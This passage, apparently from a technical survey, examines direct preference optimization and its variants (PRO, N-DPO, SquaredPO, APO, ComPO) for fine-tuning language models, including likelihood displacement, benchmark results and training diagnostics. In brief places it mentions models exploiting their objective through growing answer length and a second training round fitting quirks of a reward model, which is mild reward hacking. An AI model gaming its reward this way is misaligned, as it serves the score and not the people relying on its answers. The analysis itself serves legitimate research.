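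$$-\log \sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} \,\|\, \sigma(m)\big) + \log 2$$

The paper calls the first part the optimizer. It equals $-\frac{\beta}{2}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ plus a constant, so it rewards the preferred response and penalizes the rejected one with constant weight. When there are many responses to the same prompt, the plus or minus one half is replaced by a score for each response based on how often it beats the others.

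The second part, the regularizer, measures how far a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m)$ is from a fair coin. It is zero when the margin $m$ is zero and grows as $m$ moves away from zero in either direction, so it pulls the gap between two responses back to what it was in the reference model. Adding the two parts gives the usual DPO push, which fades as the margin grows.

The regularizer doesn't depend on which response the judge preferred, so in principle developers could apply it to any two responses, including unlabelled ones. Over all possible pairs, it is zero only if the model equals the reference model. If the two labelled responses both became less likely, their gaps to all the other responses would change, and the loss would increase.

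Standard DPO computes the regularizer only on the labelled pair. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the regularizer. The optimizer term contains the log-probabilities themselves, but its two coefficients add up to zero, so an equal fall doesn't change it either. Without comparisons to all other responses, the loss doesn't constrain the absolute level of the two log-probabilities.

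Including them all is impossible, and sampling some is slow, since generating text typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on it. The method, PRO, instead lumps all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response" $H$. Its probability needs no sampling:

$$\pi_\theta(H \mid x) = 1 - \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02, the rejected one 0.01 and everything else a total of $H = 0.97$. If the first two fall to 0.002 and 0.001, their ratio is unchanged, but $H$ rises to 0.997. With $\beta = 1$, the regularizer for each labelled response against $H$ rises from zero to 0.56.

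The version of PRO for preference pairs is equivalent to DPO with extra data in which judges declare each labelled response tied with "everything else" ($H$). Real responses are long and individually very unlikely, so $H$ has a probability of almost one both before and after training. Its log ratio is therefore almost zero, and the tie penalizes any movement of the labelled response away from its reference probability.

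If training can set each probability freely, then at the optimum the preferred response gains relative to $H$ and the rejected one loses. The preferred response must therefore end up more likely than in the reference model. The three probabilities sum to one both before and after training, so they can't all shrink, and the preferred response has the largest ratio of new probability to reference probability.

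The loss has an optimum only if the regularizer's weight, $\alpha$, is large enough. Otherwise the loss keeps decreasing as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. PRO also doesn't distinguish between the responses in $H$, so probability can still move from good unlabelled responses to bad ones.

The paper trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogues and watched for growing length, a common sign that a model is exploiting its objective. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers became much longer under DPO as the win rate fell. Under KTO the average length rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate dropped by 6.6 points. Both stayed steady under PRO. The next comparison used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, with the best $\beta$ for each method:

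| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7% |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4% |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0% |
| PRO, good or bad labels | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1% |

MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a judge model scores out of ten, and IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions. PRO did best on all three benchmarks, though without a correction for length, DPO's answers won slightly more often than those from PRO trained on pairs.

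The extra setting $\alpha$ can matter a great deal. In one test, the researchers threw away 99% of the good responses. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the model won 5.6% of comparisons and often wrote meaningless repetitions. Raising $\beta$ did not help, but raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% the model had reached on the full dataset.

### Conserving the total, or changing the penalty

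Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use a penalty that needs only the labelled pair. Let $\bar\pi$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Their method, N-DPO, uses length-normalized probabilities in DPO and adds

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2$$

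This holds the sum of the two averages at its starting value. If the averages start at 0.5 and 0.4 and both halve, the penalty is $0.48\lambda$. If they move to 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the penalty is zero and the margin is wider. With the sum fixed, the margin can widen only if the preferred response becomes more likely. The loss therefore passes the test whenever the sum is at or below its starting value.

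Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens cause the fall. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response had typically dropped by about 10. A few tokens accounted for much of the fall, which may be why answers can improve while whole responses become less likely. N-DPO mostly reduced these extreme losses and had little effect on the other tokens.

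*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty from which DPO derives. The usual KL penalty belongs to a family of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

For KL, $f(t) = t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. This is harmless when the penalty covers all responses, since their probabilities can't all shrink to 37% of their old values. But the paper proves that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. Under a mild assumption, the best solutions with that narrower penalty cut the probability of every response in the dataset to 37% of its old value or less.

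To avoid this, $f$ should be lowest at $t = 1$ or above. For the derivation of DPO to work, its slope must also go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Earlier work had required $f$ to be convex (bowl-shaped) as well, and the paper shows that this is unnecessary. Its choice, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, gives a loss called SquaredPO:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta u^+ e^{-u^+} - \beta u^- e^{-u^-}\big)$$

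SquaredPO fails the test. Once the rejected response has fallen below the preferred one, lowering both by the same amount improves the loss, because the exponential magnifies the rejected response's term more. SquaredPO probably helps instead because it reaches a large margin very quickly. At the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.01$, lowering the rejected response by 5 units gives a margin of 7.4. DPO needs a gap of 742 units for the same margin, so its training keeps widening the gap for much longer.

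The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Preferred responses still became less likely, but by less than with DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that fell in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. With SquaredPO only 4.2% did. The win rates against the original model were:

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
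| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training but barely improved on the original model. Stopping DPO after one pass would have done about as well.

### What the anchors cost

*Gradient-Gated DPO* compared several losses on Pythia-410M and Anthropic's dialogues. The table gives changes in log-probability since supervised fine-tuning:

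| Loss | Margin | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Protecting the preferred response reduced the margin by about 40%. DPO-Shift did not reduce the margin, but it barely protected the preferred response, as one would expect if its ratio was below the disentanglement band. IPO prevented most of the fall in the preferred response's likelihood without an anchor, by stopping early. A smaller margin needn't mean worse answers, since DPO got its large margin by making nearly everything less likely. Judge models preferred the gated versions to the ungated ones in 52 to 69% of cases, but the comparison used only 30 prompts.

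Im and colleagues' tests cover larger models. Each cell gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and, in brackets, the change in the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
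| DPOP | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |

DPOP mostly preserved the original model, including its win rate. The supervised term badly hurt Llama's performance, perhaps because it taught a well-trained chat model to imitate responses worse than its own. N-DPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 for all three models. For Llama, Im and colleagues report a relative gain of over 20% compared with DPO, but the scores in the table give 15%. They developed N-DPO, so independent tests of its rivals would be welcome. Adding the same penalty to SimPO gave mixed results. Llama's win rate fell slightly. OLMo's rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, but its average test score was 4.1 points lower than with plain SimPO.

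Most anchors also need tuning. The supervised term, DPOP, DPO-Shift and N-DPO each add one setting, while SquaredPO adds none. The best threshold for gating depends on the model and the data, although the default worked in all eight combinations. When the data were unbalanced, PRO's $\alpha$ determined whether the model was useless or good.

### The price of dropping the comparison

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses after tuning each over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Four compare the two responses, and four judge each response separately. They class Cal-DPO as separate, although it contains a comparison too. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B had these win rates on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests:

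| Comparing | Win rate | Judging separately | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Every comparing loss beat every separate one, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the grouping made no difference. The same held for Mistral 7B, and on mathematics with two Qwen 2.5 models, the comparing losses did as well or better. But Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear difference between the groups on the same data, and when it was trained on the easier task of summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won over 90% of comparisons.

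Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the average score of all responses to a prompt. A loss that treats responses separately keeps pushing this average up or down, even for pairs the model already ranks correctly. They suggest that this uses up capacity the model could use for harder pairs. Easy tasks leave capacity to spare, and on very hard tasks the model never gets that far, so the difference would appear only on tasks in between. Small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

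The push on the average is proportional to $w^+ - w^-$, which also determines whether a loss passes the test. If the explanation is right, an anchor has a drawback even when it works, because some of the training that could have improved the ranking goes toward the absolute level instead.

A loss can combine an anchor with a comparison. ORPO's score is the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. When $\log p$ falls by a small amount, the log-odds fall by $1/(1-p)$ times as much. If $p$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the factors are 2 and 1.67, so an equal fall in both values of $\log p$ narrows the margin. ORPO therefore has a weak anchor whenever the model already ranks the pair correctly, and it came second in the table. PRO and N-DPO also keep the comparison, and both beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in their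 developers' tests.

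## Choosing the pairs and reading the training curves

Developers can change the pairs instead of adding an anchor to the loss, because the same loss can raise the probability of the preferred response on one dataset and lower it on another.

### When a response gains probability

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a rule for the direction in which DPO pushes a response. It compares two numbers. The first is the response's true chance of winning, averaged over the opponents it meets in the data. The second is the chance that the model already implies, averaged over the same opponents:

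$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \text{average over opponents } y' \text{ of } \sigma\big(\beta u(y) - \beta u(y')\big)$$

where $u$ is a response's log ratio to the reference model. The response gains probability if its true chance is higher than the implied one, and loses probability if it is lower. The size of the change is proportional to the gap between the two chances and to how often the response occurs in the data.

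Suppose a prompt has a good, a middling and a poor answer, with Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. Before training, every log ratio is zero, so the model implies a 50% chance for any answer against any other. The middling answer's fate then depends on its opponents:

| Opponents of the middling answer | True chance of winning | First training step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poor answer | 73% | Rises |
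| Both, equally often | 50% | No change |
| Only the good answer | 27% | Falls |

In the first case, the push stops once the model's implied probability is also 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the two log ratios differ by 10.

In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one pair, so a preferred response has won all its comparisons. The model always gives it less than a 100% chance of winning, so by this rule its probability should rise at every step. For many preferred responses, it doesn't. The proof includes the effect of a response's own gradient but omits the effects of all other responses, including the downward effect of lowering the rejected one, so the rule describes only the direct effect on a response's probability.

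In the paper's own experiment, the omitted effects were large enough to change the results. The single-pair training steps described earlier followed the rule, but when the researchers took one step on all their pairs together (GPT-4o answers to 64 prompts), many of the preferred responses became less likely.

### Sampling better responses

If the data contain better answers, mediocre ones lose more of their comparisons and get pushed down. To test whether this helps, the same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the model generated 16 new answers, and a reward model chose the new preferred response from among these and the original preferred response. The researchers then repeated the procedure with samples from the newly trained model.

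The model beat the one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons after one round and 58.6% after two. Extra training explains only part of this, because the two-round model also won 54.1% of comparisons with a model trained for as many rounds on the original data. However, the same reward model chose the training answers and judged the comparisons. The paper finds no consistent sign of reward hacking, but accuracy on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, fell from 76.2% to 68.6% in the second round, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 80.8% to 77.0%. These drops suggest that the second round partly fitted the model to quirks in the reward model's scoring.

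The rule also gives a reason to use on-policy data, because training acts directly only on responses that occur in the data. If other models wrote all the pairs, those responses are texts the model would rarely produce, and its own typical answers change only through shared parameters. But on-policy data isn't enough by itself. The models that became less likely to refuse unsafe requests had trained on their own answers, and most of their pairs contained two refusals.

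*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and the quality of the rejected ones much less. It argues that strongly contrasting pairs help largely because their preferred responses are better.

### Revising an answer instead of replacing it

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* tested contrast separately from quality. In its method, CLAIR, the model being trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model minimally revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the revision keeps the outline of the answer but corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three.

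The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4 Turbo to revise its answers. They also built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. The first paired two of the model's own answers, which GPT-4 Turbo judged. The second used judged answers from other models. The third controlled for quality by having GPT-4 Turbo write a new answer instead of revising the model's.

They also introduced two losses. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for $\beta$ times the two log ratios, these are

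$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-), \qquad L_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

APO-zero pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. Apart from a constant, it is the simplified KTO loss from the previous section. APO-down lowers both responses, the rejected one further. Its loss decreases if both fall by the same amount, which is the opposite of an anchor's effect. APO-down is meant for models that already write better answers than the preferred ones in the data.

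Training lasted 18 epochs, and the researchers tested the model after each one on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the gain at the best epoch, in percentage points, and the share of tokens that the two responses in a pair have in common:

| Preferred and rejected responses | Shared tokens | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
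| Revision, original | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.95 |
| Two of the model's own answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| Two answers from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer, model's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

The score rose 7.65 points, from 41.45% to 49.10%, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. This gain overstates what a developer could expect, because the researchers used the test itself to pick the best of 18 epochs. The average gain over all epochs was 2.93 points. On a second version of the test, the best gain was 5.95 points and the average 4.39, still the highest of all the combinations. But on AlpacaEval 2, the model's own judged answers led to larger gains than the revisions did.

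The best loss mostly depended on how good the model already was compared with the preferred answers. About 80% of the preferred answers from other models came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and APO-down did best on those pairs. APO-zero did best on the revisions, which were better than the model's own answers. When the preferred answers were only slightly better than the model's average, DPO and the two APO losses scored within about a point of each other. Developers could check which case applies before training by having a judge compare the model's answers with the preferred ones. The paper also suggests choosing a loss for each pair.

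The control is harder to reconcile with the view that the quality of preferred responses matters most. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the control's preferred answers, and supervised training on them improved the model, so the answers were useful. But every loss that used the rejected answers made the model worse. A fresh answer differs from the model's in style, length and structure as well as correctness, and training can lower a relative loss through any of these differences. *DCRM* (2025) similarly proposes that training works best when useful differences make up a large share of all differences between the two responses. Quality may matter most among pairs that are equally easy to compare.

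### Two kinds of similarity

CLAIR makes the two responses in each pair more alike and reports better models. Razin and colleagues found that similar responses cause likelihood displacement. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different kinds of similarity.

CLAIR's pairs are close as text, while the CHES score measures closeness in the model's hidden embeddings. Edit distance, which measures how close two texts are, didn't predict displacement when Razin and colleagues tested it. Replies can have similar meanings but little text in common, as with "No" and "Never", which are both negative. A correct sum and a wrong one may differ by only one digit.

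If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the summed embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, the CHES formula simplifies to $\langle H^+,\; H^- - H^+ \rangle$. Two identical responses score zero, well below the typical score of a pair whose rejected response is much longer. A pair that differs only by a small edit therefore doesn't necessarily score high.

Revising a response minimally doesn't guarantee a low CHES score. When the embeddings are averaged to remove the effect of length, nearly identical responses score about zero, while responses that the model represents very differently score well below zero. Minimal revisions could therefore still be prone to displacement. The results fit this possibility, since DPO gained little from the revisions and APO-zero, which directly raises the preferred response's probability, gained the most. Computing CHES scores for the CLAIR pairs would test this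 directly.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. CLAIR improved how often the model answered questions correctly, which doesn't require the revised text to become more likely. A revision also usually changes something that matters, whereas the difference between two refusals may not matter.

A developer whose pairs differ only by minimal edits could also train without a relative objective. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains only on the corrected passage, with a supervised loss. DPO would also lower the probability of the original passage, and the paper leaves a comparison of the two methods to future work.

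### Learning from pairs the model can't separate

Filtering by CHES discards pairs that may still contain information. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* tries to use such pairs without applying a preference loss to them. It selects them by another kind of similarity, counting a pair as noisy if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. A pair can meet this condition even if the responses share no text and the label is correct.

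The method, ComPO, first trains the model with DPO on the remaining pairs. It then processes the noisy ones in these steps:

1. Make 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the output layer, each starting from the current model.
2. Count a change as a success only if it raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one.
3. Add up the successful changes and subtract the failed ones. Discard the smallest entries of the result, which in practice leaves about 1% of the weights to update.
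4. Move the weights in that direction, or skip the update if no more than 20% of the changes succeeded.

No step requires a gradient. A change that makes both responses less likely fails the test in step 2, however much it widens the margin, so the test works as an anchor. The combined update doesn't have to pass this test. In repeated trials on one pair for each of two models, the preferred response never became less likely and the rejected one never became more likely, but the shifts in probability were tiny. In one trial, the preferred log-probability went from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one from −47.410 to −47.520.

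The researchers ran ComPO on just 100 noisy pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | With ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

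Leaving out the noisy pairs made little difference, so a small gap in log-probability seems to be a poor guide to which pairs do harm. Adding ComPO helped all four models on this benchmark. But the 26.2% for instruction-tuned Mistral matches the best of five runs in the paper's repeated trials. Those runs averaged 25.0%, less than one point above DPO. The same model's win rate on Arena-Hard dropped from 14.4% to 10.5%. The paper suggests this may be because its answers were shorter and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. Running ComPO on 100 ordinary pairs would show whether the noisy pairs matter or whether any extra tuning of this kind helps.

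An online version samples answers from the current model and takes smaller steps as the model drifts from the reference. It needs no new labels and did better than the offline version on all three models tested.

### What to record during training

Loss and margin can't distinguish run A from run B in the earlier example, where the preferred response's probability rose in one run and fell in the other. Four more measurements help tell them apart.

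Developers should plot the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately, on both training and held-out pairs, because a widening margin can hide a fall in both. This happened with DPO in the Pythia-410M run from *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where the rejected response's log-probability fell by 26.35 while the greedy answer's rose by 5.85.

Before training, developers can have the reference model write a few answers to each held-out prompt, then track the log-probability of those answers as training proceeds. Their average fall estimates the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained one, by the identity used earlier to explain why some decline is unavoidable. Developers can compare the fall in the preferred responses with this average. If the saved answers fall by 4 units and the preferred responses by 5, most of the decline may be general drift. If the preferred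 responses fall by 30 instead, training is pushing them down in particular.

The current model's log-probability for its own new answers, averaged per token, measures how concentrated its predictions are. This average rises when the model puts more probability on fewer continuations and falls when its predictions spread out.

A judge or checker should grade fresh answers to a fixed set of prompts, with separate results for facts, mathematics and unsafe requests.

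The combinations below are a starting point for diagnosis, based on the experiments described so far:

| Preferred | Rejected | Fresh samples | Grades | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Little change | Better | Training is working as intended |
| Falls | Falls further | Little change | Better or the same | Benign displacement |
| Falls | Falls further | More concentrated | Repetitive answers | Squeezing |
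| Falls | Falls further | More spread out | Garbled answers | Training has gone on too long |
| Falls | Falls further | Any | Much worse on one kind of prompt | Probability has moved to bad answers |
| Rises | Rises | Any | The same or worse | The upward push is too strong |
| Rises | Falls | Any | Worse | Poor preferred answers, or irrelevant differences within pairs |

The first step depends on the explanation. For squeezing, one can weaken the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. If training has gone on too long, an earlier checkpoint may be enough. If one kind of prompt gets much worse, it is worth inspecting the pairs for that prompt, since they may contain two answers of the same type. If both responses rise, a supervised term may have too much weight. An anchor won't help in that case, because the preferred response is already rising and the problem is in the data.

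The log-probability curves can't replace grading. In the CLAIR study, the curves for the revised answers and for the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers looked very similar, but with APO-zero, the model trained on the revised answers gained 7.65 points at its best, while the one trained on the fresh answers lost 1.70. Developers who use the grades to choose a checkpoint should report the final score on different prompts, or the choice will inflate the result.
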